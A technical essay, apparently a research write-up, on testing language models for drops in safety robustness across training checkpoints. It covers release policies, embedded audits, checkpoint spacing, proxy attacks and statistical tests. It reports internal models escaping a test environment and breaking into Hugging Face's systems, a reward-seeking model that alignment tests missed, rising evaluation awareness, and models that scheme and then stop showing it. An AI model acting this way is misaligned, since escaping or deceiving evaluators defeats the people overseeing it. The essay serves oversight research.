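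### The triggers that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's rules used to be more specific. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required the company to repeat its tests every three months. In October 2024 it changed the interval to a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts gains in efficiency as well as extra computation, so three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient is a ninefold increase.

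Anthropic (2026) explains that it finished its latest round of tests three days late and that the extra days improved the tests. The three-month rule had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The current policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic apparently removed the trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole document.

Anthropic's complaint about rushed tests is reasonable, and evaluators face the same trade-off between testing more checkpoints and testing each one well. But Anthropic was describing laborious attempts to find the limits of a model's abilities, and sending a fixed set of phishing requests to another checkpoint takes much less staff time.

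### What a compute trigger assumes

Compute triggers suit dangerous capabilities because developers expect these to rise as training continues. If a capability c never falls as compute C grows, two tests put limits on everything between them:

c(C₁) ≤ c(C) ≤ c(C₂) whenever C₁ < C < C₂

Safety buffers apply the same reasoning to the period after the latest test. Suppose a model passes only if it is forecast to stay below the danger threshold with six times as much effective compute, and the next test is due after a fourfold increase. If the forecast is right, the model won't cross the threshold between tests.

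Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, but the company found that it couldn't confidently predict such buffers. In one area its tests weren't designed to establish the buffer, so it relied on rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more cautious, listing as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, are closer to robustness than capabilities are.

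If robustness can both rise and fall during training, the inequality fails, and two good scores put no limit on how bad the model was between them. Compute is also a poor measure of how much safety training has happened, since safety training may use only a tiny share of total compute.

Suppose the developer of the phishing chatbot from the previous section last tested it just before safety training, when it had used 100 units of compute. Safety training takes 5,000 steps and uses one more unit. For simplicity, efficiency stays the same.

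| Point in training | Total compute | Growth since last test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 100 | 1× | 40% |
| Step 2,000 | 100.4 | 1.004× | 18% |
| Step 3,000 | 100.6 | 1.006× | 27% |
| Step 5,000 | 101 | 1.01× | 17% |
| Next test due | 400 | 4× | |

All of safety training, including the apparent reversal, happens within a 1% increase in compute. The developer could repeat the stage almost 300 times before a fourfold trigger required a test. If training had used compute C by the last test, a trigger at m × C falls within the next stage only if that stage uses at least (m − 1) × C. For a fourfold trigger, the stage would have to use three times as much compute as all the training before it. Even a reinforcement learning stage as large as pretraining would only double the total.

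A six-month limit wouldn't help if safety training took two weeks. The developer would presumably test the finished chatbot before releasing it, but that test would give a single score of 17%.

Compute is also becoming a less reliable indicator of capabilities. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities "without as much training" as before.

### Triggers that depend on noticing a change

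The triggers now in force avoid this arithmetic but have other gaps. Anthropic's rule for public releases applies to models that are significantly more capable. A new version that is equally capable but easier to attack wouldn't meet that condition, so Anthropic might not have to publish anything about it until the next Risk Report. OpenAI likewise considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed.

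Both companies have a second rule that could cover a loss of robustness. Anthropic must act if it finds that an internal model poses much greater risks of misalignment. OpenAI must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. But each rule applies only once the company has evidence of a problem, and it usually needs tests to detect a loss of robustness, so these rules can't replace scheduled testing.

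Triggers tied to a stage of development would work better for safety training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would apply however little compute the run used, but it would reveal a reversal within the run only if the documentation included tests from several points during it.

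### Outside evaluators during training

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators have access to a company's systems, staff and documents similar to that of its employees. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident, though they couldn't query the model involved. Internal models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

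During training, these evaluators would test checkpoints for scheming, reward-seeking and evaluation awareness, and track how each changes. They could read the developer's own test records for tendencies that rise and then suddenly fall, and check the training data from the same period to find out why. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, whose written mentions of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during capability training.

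They list four ways to time an assessment: when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced at a time the evaluator chooses. They recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months and a targeted investigation after any serious incident. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they suggest periodic visits in the meantime.

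The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

Embedded evaluators can miss misalignment if their tests are weak, just as weak attacks failed to reveal the collapse of image classifiers. Charnock and colleagues describe an experimental Anthropic model, Hacker-Opus, that had learned to seek reward. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in this checkpoint, even though it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

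### Is it enough to test the final model?

There is a good case for concentrating on the final model, because it is the only version the public uses and a dip that has fully recovered by release harms no customer. Developers also discard most intermediate checkpoints. Testing them takes staff time that could go to testing the final model more thoroughly, which was Anthropic's complaint about its three-month rule. Expert investigations can also be slow and expensive. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two they had planned, and their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and a large message board used roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

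Extra checkpoints also bring more false alarms, and investigating one could delay a release for no reason.

But a model can do harm before its public release. Companies use new models internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with access to sensitive systems. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Some models are never released to the public, so a rule that depends on release never applies to them. The companies have partly accepted this argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places alignment testing at internal deployment, before external release, and Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment.

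Internal use justifies testing a model before employees start relying on it, but not necessarily testing every thousandth training step. Following the whole trajectory helps to interpret the final score. Suppose two chatbots finish safety training with an attack success rate of 17%. One has stayed close to 17% for the last 2,000 steps, while the other was at 35% only 300 steps before the end. The second result is more likely to be a lucky point in a noisy run, and a little further fine-tuning might undo it. Testing only the final checkpoints can't distinguish these chatbots, or distinguish a model that never schemed from one that schemed earlier in training and then stopped showing it, a possibility that worries Apollo Research.

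Testing checkpoints during training also need not delay a release, because evaluators can work in parallel with training. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with tests that evaluators write and developers run on their own checkpoints. It would be sensible to run a small, fixed test throughout training and save more demanding tests for the final model and any checkpoint where the small test shows a large change.

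### Who chooses the checkpoints

The choice of checkpoints influences what an evaluator finds, much as a toxicologist's choice of doses limits which no-effect levels a study can produce. Developers usually choose the checkpoints, since they decide which ones to save and share, and they also know the results of their own tests.

This gives them a lot of room to produce a good-looking curve, even without faking a single result. Suppose safety training has no effect, so the scores differ only by independent noise. If the developer tests just four checkpoints, the attack success rate will fall steadily across them 1 time in 24. If the developer tests more and then picks four to report, keeping them in training order, the chance of finding four that show steady improvement rises quickly:

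| Checkpoints tested | Chance that some four show steady improvement |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% |

A developer can make the same kind of selection without intending to mislead anyone, for example when an engineer drops a few checkpoints because they "look like outliers." An evaluator who has seen all 20 scores and wants to demonstrate a reversal can also easily find a few checkpoints that appear to show one.

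Both sides should therefore agree on the schedule before the run starts, when neither knows the results. They should list the steps at which the developer will save checkpoints and specify whether these contain the current weights or a running average. They should also fix the prompts, attack, judge, number of attempts and margin. The right spacing between checkpoints depends on the shortest dip the evaluator needs to detect.

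If the developer knows the schedule in advance, the training team could time its fixes so that the model is at its best at the scheduled steps. To prevent this, the developer could save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the evaluator could draw one at random from each block of 1,000 steps once that block is complete. They would agree on the method of drawing beforehand. This would keep the surprise of an unannounced assessment without letting the evaluator pick checkpoints by their scores.

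The agreement should also require developers to log each change of plan during the run and keep the checkpoints from abandoned branches, since a developer may have abandoned a branch because robustness fell. Charnock and colleagues recommend requiring developers to give a specific reason when they refuse an evaluator's request for information, and the same rule could apply when a scheduled checkpoint is missing.

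An evaluator who sees a suspicious change should still be free to test more checkpoints around it. When publishing the results, the evaluator should identify these extra checkpoints, because they were chosen after seeing the scores, and should include every scheduled checkpoint, whatever its score.

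## How many checkpoints to test, and where

A developer and an evaluator who agree on a schedule before training have to decide how many checkpoints to include and how far apart to space them. The cases so far differ widely on both points. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used an unusually long series, testing the 7B Think version of OLMo 3 at 16 checkpoints from SFT to the final release. They gave it the same 76 tasks each time and measured how often its answers showed "instrumental" reasoning, such as evading shutdown or deceiving people, which could help an AI system pursue almost any goal.

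| Case | Levels tested | Spacing | Replication | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, fast adversarial training | 30, one per epoch | Even, about 390 batches | Two runs shown | Missed reversal |
| Household robot planner | 6 | 20 to 70 steps | One seed, 32 tasks | Invented reversal |
| VibeThinker-3B, exploratory run | 5 | Even, 10 iterations | One run | Invented reversal |
| OLMo 3 32B, evaluation awareness | 5 in pretraining, several in SFT, 1 in DPO, 10 in reinforcement learning | By stage | One run, 444 prompts | Missed reversal |
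| OLMo 3 7B, instrumental reasoning | 16 | Widening, 25 to 325 steps | One run, 76 tasks | Invented peak |
| OpenAI's o3, coding style | 4 | Even | One run | Missed reversal |
| Standard 90-day rat study | 3 doses and a control | Two- to fourfold | At least 20 animals per group | Missed reversal |
| Bisphenol A, CLARITY study | 5 doses and a control | Tenfold | About 8 to 50 rats of each sex per group | Either |
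| Data sets in the EFSA review | At least 5 doses and a control | Varied | Different animals in each group | Invented reversal |

In both toxicology and machine learning, studies that test widely spaced doses or checkpoints tend to miss reversals, and studies with few observations at each dose or checkpoint tend to report false ones.

Testing another checkpoint costs much less than testing another dose group, but it adds less replication, because the checkpoint comes from the same training run whereas a dose group adds new animals.

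### The chance of catching a dip

Suppose robustness dips for w training steps and the evaluator tests a checkpoint every G steps. When the dip starts, the next tested checkpoint is between 0 and G steps away. If the dip is equally likely to start at any step, every distance in that range is equally likely, and the evaluator catches the dip when the distance is no more than w. So

P(at least one tested checkpoint falls in the dip) = min(1, w / G)

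This example uses a 3,000-step run with a 300-step dip and a budget of 12,000 responses for the whole run. The first checkpoint is at step 0 and the last at step 3,000. The last two columns assume an attack success rate near 20%.

| Checkpoints | Sampling gap | Chance of catching the dip | Responses per checkpoint | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750 | 40% | 2,400 | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
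| 11 | 300 | 100% | 1,091 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 21 | 150 | 100%, at least twice | 571 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Testing 11 checkpoints instead of 5 guarantees that one falls in the dip and raises the standard error at each checkpoint by only 0.4 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so dividing a fixed number of responses among more checkpoints reduces precision relatively little.

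The 40% includes dips that start in the last 300 steps and are still under way when training ends. The evaluator would see these as a decline. With five checkpoints, the chance of catching a dip that recovers before the end is only one in three.

One checkpoint inside the dip is also weak evidence, since a single misleading score could explain it. To guarantee two, the gap between checkpoints must be at most w/2, so the table includes 21 checkpoints.

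The part of a dip deep enough to detect may be shorter than the whole dip. If robustness falls steadily by D points and then recovers steadily, the drop exceeds a margin of m points for only a fraction 1 − m/D of the dip. A 300-step dip that is 20 points deep exceeds a 5-point margin for 225 steps, so guaranteeing that a checkpoint lands in that part takes 15 checkpoints, compared with 11 for the whole dip.

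Nobody knows how long dips in language models typically last, so an evaluator has to choose w with little evidence. It is more honest to report that no dip longer than the sampling gap appeared than to report that robustness never dipped.

### What more prompts can't fix

The standard errors in the table leave out checkpoint noise. With checkpoint noise of standard deviation σ, the variance of a score from n independent responses is

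σ² + p(1 − p) / n

Collecting more responses shrinks only the second term. If σ is 2 points, the smallest significant difference is 6.0 points with 5 checkpoints and 6.5 with 11, so the extra checkpoints reduce precision even less than before. Collecting ten times as many responses, 120,000 in total, would lower the five-checkpoint figure only to 5.6 points.

Heineman and colleagues found the same limit in tests of ability. When they took random subsets of benchmarks, some benchmarks hardly improved with more than about 1,000 questions. Their largest benchmark, with about 30,000 machine-written questions, had more checkpoint noise than a 300-question sample of an easy science test.

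An evaluator can reduce this noise by averaging over several neighbouring checkpoints. The two ways to do this have very different effects on a dip. *MaP* (Wang, Tian et al., 2025) averaged the weights of the last few checkpoints and tested the merged model. If the noise is independent, merging N checkpoints divides its variance by N. In one comparison, merging four made scores follow training progress more closely on 13 of 14 benchmarks.

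However, Wang and colleagues measured stability by how consistently later checkpoints beat earlier ones. A real reversal would count as instability on that measure, and a method that hid it would look like an improvement. Merging checkpoints may hide a reversal, since in Pan's experiment a running average of the weights stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Testing each checkpoint separately and averaging the scores is safer, because the individual scores remain available and averaging shrinks the dip by a predictable amount.

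An evaluator has to measure checkpoint noise before allowing for it. Heineman and colleagues treated the spread of 30 checkpoints as the true noise and checked how closely smaller samples matched it. Five checkpoints usually gave an estimate that was off by less than 100%. Twenty came within 20% at least 95% of the time on most benchmarks. The result for 20 is a bit optimistic because those checkpoints were drawn from the same 30. For 20 new checkpoints with independent, normally distributed noise, the chance of coming within 20% is about 78%.

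### Even, logarithmic, stage-based and adaptive spacing

When the gaps G₁, G₂, … are unequal and the run has T steps in all, the formula becomes

P(catching the dip) = [ min(G₁, w) + min(G₂, w) + … ] / T

Widening a gap already longer than the dip's length, w, does not increase this sum, but narrowing a gap below w reduces it. So if the dip could start anywhere, spacing a given number of checkpoints evenly is at least as good as any other spacing.

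Logarithmic spacing multiplies the step number by a fixed factor from one checkpoint to the next. Seven checkpoints at steps 0, 94, 188, 375, 750, 1,500 and 3,000 catch a 300-step dip about 43% of the time, compared with 60% for seven evenly spaced ones. Logarithmic spacing does worst late in training, with only a 20% chance of catching a dip in the second half of the run.

Concentrating on the early steps makes sense in pretraining. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes saving checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, because behaviour changes fastest at the beginning and storing every step would take too much space. Toxicologists likewise favour testing low doses, but in safety training the end of the run usually matters most.

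A set of 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, chosen for tracking how the model represents harmful requests, shows how uneven a schedule can become:

| Part of training | Checkpoints | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining, steps 0 to 9,000 | 10 | 1,000 steps |
| Main pretraining, steps 10,000 to 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 steps |
| Main pretraining, steps 100,000 to 900,000 | 9 | 100,000 steps |
| Two later stages of pretraining | 7 | Irregular |
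| Finished base model, SFT, DPO and final Instruct model | 4 | One each |

This schedule is certain to catch a 5,000-step dip that falls within the first 10,000 steps. The chance drops to 50% between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and to 5% after that. Averaged over all 900,000 steps, the chance is 11%, compared with 15% if the same 28 checkpoints were evenly spaced. The schedule suits a study of how representations form, but it would be a poor choice for safety training because it includes only one checkpoint each for SFT and DPO. The largest single shift in the model's representation of harmful requests came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, and no checkpoints between them were tested.

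Uneven spacing also distorts graphs. If a graph spaces all 39 checkpoints equally, a slow drift over 100,000 steps looks as sudden as a change over 1,000. Plotting the checkpoints by step number avoids this.

Stage-based spacing puts tests where the data or the objective changes, which is where a developer has the most reason to expect a change in behaviour. But one test per stage can't reveal a reversal within that stage. The twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints that Latif and colleagues tested belong to several branches of training, and no branch has more than four points. A better schedule has several checkpoints in every stage, including one shortly after it begins. Where that isn't possible, evaluators can follow Bharadwaj and Kirk, who drew dotted lines across the transitions they hadn't measured.

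The instrumental-reasoning study shows the problem with concentrating tests in one stage. The rate of instrumental reasoning was 25.0% after SFT, 38.2% after DPO, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end. The fall from step 200 to the end is about five standard errors, so response noise can't explain it. The peak at step 200 is doubtful, because it is only nine tasks (1.5 standard errors) above step 175 and six tasks (1 standard error) above step 275. Ten checkpoints in a row, from DPO to step 450, averaged 38%, so the data fit a plateau about as well as a peak. A second AI judge also agreed with the first on only 55% of the tasks at step 200, compared with 88% at the end.

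Alparslan and colleagues attribute part of the rise to early reinforcement learning, but most of it had already happened by the end of DPO. The whole rise also depends on one SFT checkpoint, which may have scored low by chance, like the controls in the bisphenol A study. They tested seven checkpoints between steps 50 and 275, and they would have learned more about the rise by moving some of those tests to SFT and DPO.

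Adaptive spacing uses early results to choose the next checkpoints. An evaluator could test the two ends and the middle, then keep dividing whichever interval shows the largest change. Each test halves the interval, so about five further tests can locate a lasting collapse somewhere in 3,000 steps to within 100 steps. But the method can miss a dip that has recovered, because the results at both ends of the interval look the same and give the evaluator no reason to test between them. Adaptive tests therefore work best when added to a grid of evenly spaced checkpoints.

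### Saving often and testing twice

The most practical design has two passes. The developer saves many checkpoints, and the evaluator screens them with a quick test, then runs a stronger test on the parts of training that look suspicious.

Developers have to save checkpoints before they can choose which ones to test. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so saving every 50 steps of a 3,000-step run uses about one terabyte. Storing that much costs little compared with training. Developers can sometimes fill a gap later by repeating part of the run, as cbai-eval-awareness did for the first 100 SFT steps of OLMo 3 32B. But the repeat may not reproduce a short dip unless it makes the same random choices as the original run.

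The first pass can tolerate false alarms if responding to them takes little time. For example, Li and colleagues set an alarm for a 10-point fall in robustness, which they measured on one random batch of validation images every 20 training batches. If that validation batch held 128 images, like their training batches, the difference between two tests has a standard error of about 6 points when robustness is near 40%. Noise alone would then trigger an alarm in about 5% of tests, or roughly once per epoch. Each false alarm led to only a few batches of slower training. The same threshold would be too sensitive for an evaluator whose second test takes days.

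The second pass needs fresh prompts. A checkpoint that stands out in the first pass usually does so partly by chance, and retesting it on the same prompts can reproduce the error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a team that picked its best checkpoints with a 36-question test. When the team retested them on 500 samples, their peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. Selection alone could produce a drop of that size. Near 50% accuracy, a 36-question test has a standard error of 8.3 points, so the best of five equally good checkpoints would score almost 10 points too high on average if their errors were independent. The overall winner remained the best of its family in the larger test.

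The second pass should include neighbouring checkpoints on both sides of the suspected dip and, because of checkpoint noise, more than one checkpoint inside it. Every checkpoint in this pass should get the same fresh prompts. The final analysis still has to correct for choosing the dip after seeing the first results.

The evaluator should also run the strong test in some randomly chosen intervals that looked fine, because the screen may have missed something. Suppose 24 screened checkpoints raised no suspicion, and the evaluator retests four of them at random. If the screen missed a collapse that affects half of the 24, the chance that at least one of the four reveals it is 95%. If it missed a dip that covers only three of them, the chance is 44%. Random retests are therefore better at revealing that the screen doesn't work than at finding a single short dip.

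### Cheap tests and how they fail

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) measured how well fast tests predict the result of a slow one. The slow test combined six attacks, which together made 727 attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. A request counted as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked. The test took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100, a common data-centre chip, or six days per model.

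They compared it with three quick tests. Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged. Prefilling supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The third test is the kind of embedding attack that Xhonneux and colleagues used in training. The first two take about a second per request, and the embedding attack takes about five.

Direct prompting was the best of the three at ranking models. Across six model families, its rank correlation with the resource-intensive test was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two. It was also the best at ranking versions of Llama 3 8B after 1 to 300 steps of safety training with a method called circuit breakers. Ranking these versions is close to an evaluator's problem, but all the models were small, and a similar test with adversarial training compared only four checkpoints.

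But a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that a proxy will reveal a reversal. Suppose ten checkpoints improve steadily, and a proxy swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The proxy orders five neighbouring pairs wrongly and shows four false reversals, yet its rank correlation with the true order is 0.94. Correlations across very different models mostly reflect large differences, while a reversal may be a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints.

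Direct prompting also loses sensitivity as models improve. Beyer and colleagues found that it rarely succeeded more than 5% of the time except on very weak models, and that it needed at least 50 prompts to rank models better than embedding attacks did. Even 300 prompts may be too few to compare checkpoints within one run. An even chance of detecting a rise in the direct success rate from 1% to 2% requires about 1,130 independent prompts per checkpoint. Embedding attacks succeed more often, so their scores can change more between checkpoints.

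Tests that take little compute can also get the direction of change wrong. In Pan's run, the three-step attack showed robustness rising during a collapse. Probes, simple classifiers like the one Heidari and colleagues trained on a model's internal activity, need no generated answers but can fail in another way. In OLMo 3 7B, probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly before training had begun, because the two sets of prompts used different words. An evaluator relying on that score would have seen hardly any change during training, whatever the model learned.

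A more promising option is to replace a yes-or-no outcome with a continuous one. Heineman and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of checking whether they produced it. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio on one coding benchmark from 2.0 to 41.8. An evaluator could track the probability of a fixed refusal or a fixed harmful answer, which removes the randomness of sampling. However, their benchmarks covered only knowledge, maths and coding. A model can also become less likely to give a particular refusal just because it has learned to phrase refusals differently.

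Since these tests fail in different ways, it makes sense to screen with two of them and follow up a drop in either with the strong test. The evaluator should also run the strong test on the first and last checkpoints to see whether the screening tests track the overall change.

### Dividing the budget

Beyer and colleagues' running times make it possible to work out an example. Suppose an evaluator has about 720 hours on one H100 for a 3,000-step run. That pays for the full six-attack test at five checkpoints, which catches a 300-step dip 40% of the time. The same budget can instead pay for two passes:

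| Use | Tests | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screening every 100 steps | 31 checkpoints, 300 prompts, direct prompting and embedding attacks | 16 |
| Start and end of the run | 2 checkpoints, 100 prompts, six attacks | 96 |
| The two most suspicious intervals | 8 checkpoints, 100 prompts, six attacks | 385 |
| Randomly chosen intervals | 4 checkpoints, 100 prompts, six attacks | 192 |
| Total | | 689 |

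Screening the whole run takes about a ninth as long as a single full test, but the estimate at each strongly tested checkpoint is less precise. Near a 50% success rate, its standard error rises from 2.9 points with 300 prompts to 5.0 with 100. If two of the four checkpoints in a suspicious interval lie inside the dip and two outside, the difference between the two pairs' averages also has a standard error of 5 points, ignoring checkpoint noise. That is still precise enough to detect a dip of about 10 points. An evaluator with a smaller margin would have to drop one of the two intervals and use more prompts in the other.

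The best number of responses per checkpoint depends on how noisy the checkpoints are. Suppose each checkpoint has a fixed cost F, for loading the model and setting up the test, and each response costs c. The average of m neighbouring checkpoints with n responses each has a variance of (σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / m and costs m(F + cn). For a given budget, the variance is smallest when

n = √( (F / c) × p(1 − p) / σ² )

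If loading a checkpoint uses as much of the budget as 100 responses, σ is 2 points and the attack success rate is 20%, then n is 200 responses per checkpoint. A budget equivalent to 12,000 responses covers 40 checkpoints, 77 steps apart. A 300-step dip contains at least three of them, and their average has a standard error of 2.0 points. With 11 checkpoints and the same budget, a dip may contain only one, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The formula assumes that checkpoint noise is independent. If the noise carries over from one checkpoint to the next, neighbouring scores are less informative, and it is better to spread the checkpoints further apart.

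Attacks need a separate share of the budget, because testing more checkpoints or prompts doesn't correct for a weak attack. The evaluator should record each attack's results separately. Suppose five attacks together break 60% of requests throughout training, while the success rate of a sixth jumps from 10% to 50%. If the sixth succeeds independently of the others, the combined rate rises only 16 points, from 64% to 80%, which understates the 40-point loss of robustness to the sixth attack.

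The evaluator can also repeat training with new seeds. Repeating a large run from the beginning usually takes too much compute, but repeating only its safety training may not. In the phishing chatbot example, safety training used about 1% of the total compute, so four more runs from the same starting checkpoint would add about 4%. If the training method causes a dip in half of all runs, at least one of four new seeds will have the dip 94% of the time. The evaluator can screen these runs with a less demanding test and use the strong test only around any dips.

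When even the safety training is too expensive to repeat, smaller models can give a rough idea of seed noise. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses eight seeds and ten checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter model from PolyPythias, a public set of pretraining runs that differ in their seeds. It calls PolyPythias the only such public set its researchers knew of, although Heineman and colleagues had already released twenty 1-billion-parameter models and scores for about 3,200 of their intermediate checkpoints. Neither set involves safety training, so an evaluator would have to train small models on the developer's own safety data to find out whether they dip too.

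The analysis of PolyPythias pools the noise across all ten checkpoints, assuming that it stays roughly constant during pretraining. This would be risky in a search for reversals, because a temporary increase in the spread between seeds can reveal a collapse, and pooling would average it out. An evaluator with several seeds should therefore calculate the spread separately at each step, and save extra checkpoints in the large run around any step where it suddenly grows.

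## Statistical tests for a reversal

Suppose an evaluator tests five evenly spaced checkpoints on 500 prompts each and measures robustness of 60%, 72%, 78%, 70% and 71%. Robustness seems to peak at the third checkpoint and then drop by 8 points. With prompt noise alone, the standard error of that drop is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 2.8 points

so the drop is 2.9 standard errors. If each checkpoint also has 4 points of checkpoint noise, the standard error grows to √(2.8² + 4² + 4²), or 6.3 points, and the drop is only 1.3 standard errors.

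Which figure to use depends on the question. A developer choosing between the third and fourth checkpoints only needs to know which set of weights is more robust, so accounting for prompt noise is enough. An evaluator testing for a reversal wants to know whether training had begun to reduce robustness, and must also include checkpoint noise because the drop may be temporary.

### The right null hypothesis

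A significance test measures how surprising the data would be under a null hypothesis, which in many standard tests is that nothing changes. If prompt noise is the only noise counted, the five scores are overwhelming evidence against that null, but mostly because robustness rose from 60% to 72% at the start. The null would also be rejected if robustness had improved steadily, so rejecting it doesn't establish a reversal.

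The null for a reversal should be that robustness never falls. If m₁ to m₅ are the true values at the five checkpoints,

H₀: m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ m₃ ≤ m₄ ≤ m₅

The null hypothesis is that robustness never falls between checkpoints, though it may rise or stay flat. The evaluator can set the test's threshold using a flat curve, which is the most likely of these to cause a false alarm because a real rise between two checkpoints makes it harder for noise to produce an apparent fall. A test that rarely gives false alarms when robustness is flat will give them even less often when robustness is rising. *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* and *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) both calibrate their tests on a flat curve for this reason.

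### Trend tests that miss a peak

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test looks for a steady trend. It takes every pair of observations from different groups and counts how often the later one is higher. For pass/fail results with equal numbers of prompts, this amounts to a weighted sum of the scores:

−4 × 60 − 2 × 72 + 0 × 78 + 2 × 70 + 4 × 71 = 40

The sum would be about zero for a flat curve. Here it is 3.1 standard errors above zero, counting only prompt noise, so the test result is a clear upward trend. The middle checkpoint has a weight of zero, so the sum would be the same if that checkpoint had scored 40% instead of 78%.

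A test for a trend can also miss an effect that rises and then falls, because the two changes can offset each other. *Umbrella Tests for one-way layouts*, from Washington University in St. Louis, analyses the metabolic rates of deer, which rise until July and August and then fall. The test for a rising trend gives p = 0.28, while a test for a rise and fall with its peak in those months gives p = 0.00001.

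Toxicologists often use the Williams test, which compares each dose group with the control after smoothing the dose groups into a monotonic curve. In the worked series, it would replace the last three scores with their average, 73%, and find that later checkpoints are more robust than the first. *Nonparametric Procedures for Comparing Umbrella Pattern Treatment Effects with a Control* (Chen and Wolfe, 1993) reports that a rank-based version of the test lost power sharply in simulations when the response turned down at high doses. The Dunnett test doesn't assume a monotonic curve, but it also compares each group only with the control. It wouldn't reveal the fall either, because all four later checkpoints score above the first checkpoint's 60%.

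### A curve that bends need not turn

Another common method is to fit a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², and look for a significant negative c. But a negative c only means that the curve bends downward, which also happens if robustness rises quickly and then levels off.

Suppose the scores had been 60%, 72%, 73%, 73% and 73%, with no fall. With prompt noise as the only source of error, the quadratic term is 3.3 standard errors from zero. The fitted curve peaks shortly before the fourth checkpoint and drops almost 3 points by the fifth. Fast early improvement is common in training, so this levelled-off series is a useful check on the other tests too.

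*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) showed that the quadratic test can produce false positives 100% of the time under realistic conditions, for example when the true curve is a logarithm. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) re-examined a study of 188 workers that had used a significant quadratic term to conclude that creativity peaked at moderate use of AI. But 38% of the workers were at the low end of the scale, where creativity rose steeply with use. Fitting them required a sharply bent quadratic, which kept bending where there was little data. When Simonsohn removed those workers, the apparent decline among heavy users disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

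### Comparison with the best monotonic fit

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the scores. *MSstatsResponse* (Szvetecz, Kohler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual algorithm, which averages neighbouring values whenever they are in the wrong order. In the worked series, 78 comes before 70, so both become 74. Because 74 is still above the final 71, all three values become 73. The best fit is therefore 60, 72, 73, 73, 73.

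The test measures how far the scores are from this fit. The squared differences add up to 5² + 3² + 2² = 38. Dividing this sum by the noise variance gives 9.6 with prompt noise alone and 1.9 with checkpoint noise. The evaluator then simulates many flat runs with the same noise, fits each one the same way, and counts how often the mismatch is at least as large.

Standard F-tables don't apply to an isotonic fit, because the number of separate levels in the fitted curve depends on the data. The test in *MSstatsResponse* compares the isotonic fit with a flat line to find out whether a drug has any effect, so it can't show that a response changes direction.

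### The largest drop from the running best

This test is easier to explain to a developer, and it works as follows:

1. Subtract each score from the best score before it. In the worked series, the largest drop is 78 − 70 = 8 points.
2. Simulate a run with flat robustness, adding both prompt noise and checkpoint noise to every score.
3. Find the largest drop in the simulated run, wherever it occurs.
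4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated runs with a drop of at least 8 points.

With five checkpoints and prompt noise alone, the largest drop must exceed about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level. Adding 4 points of checkpoint noise raises that threshold to about 16 points. The 8-point drop stops being significant once checkpoint noise reaches about 1 point, so an evaluator who hasn't measured checkpoint noise can't tell whether the drop is significant. If noise carries over from one checkpoint to the next, the simulated runs must include that correlation.

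A related test from Zhao and Kaplan's *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity* (2025) compares only neighbouring points but shows where the fall occurred. It divides each drop by its standard error and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold again comes from simulating a flat curve, and is based on the largest standardised drop in each simulation. Zhao and Kaplan calculate that 2,820 simulations are enough to be 99% sure that the false-positive rate is at most 6% when the target is 5%.

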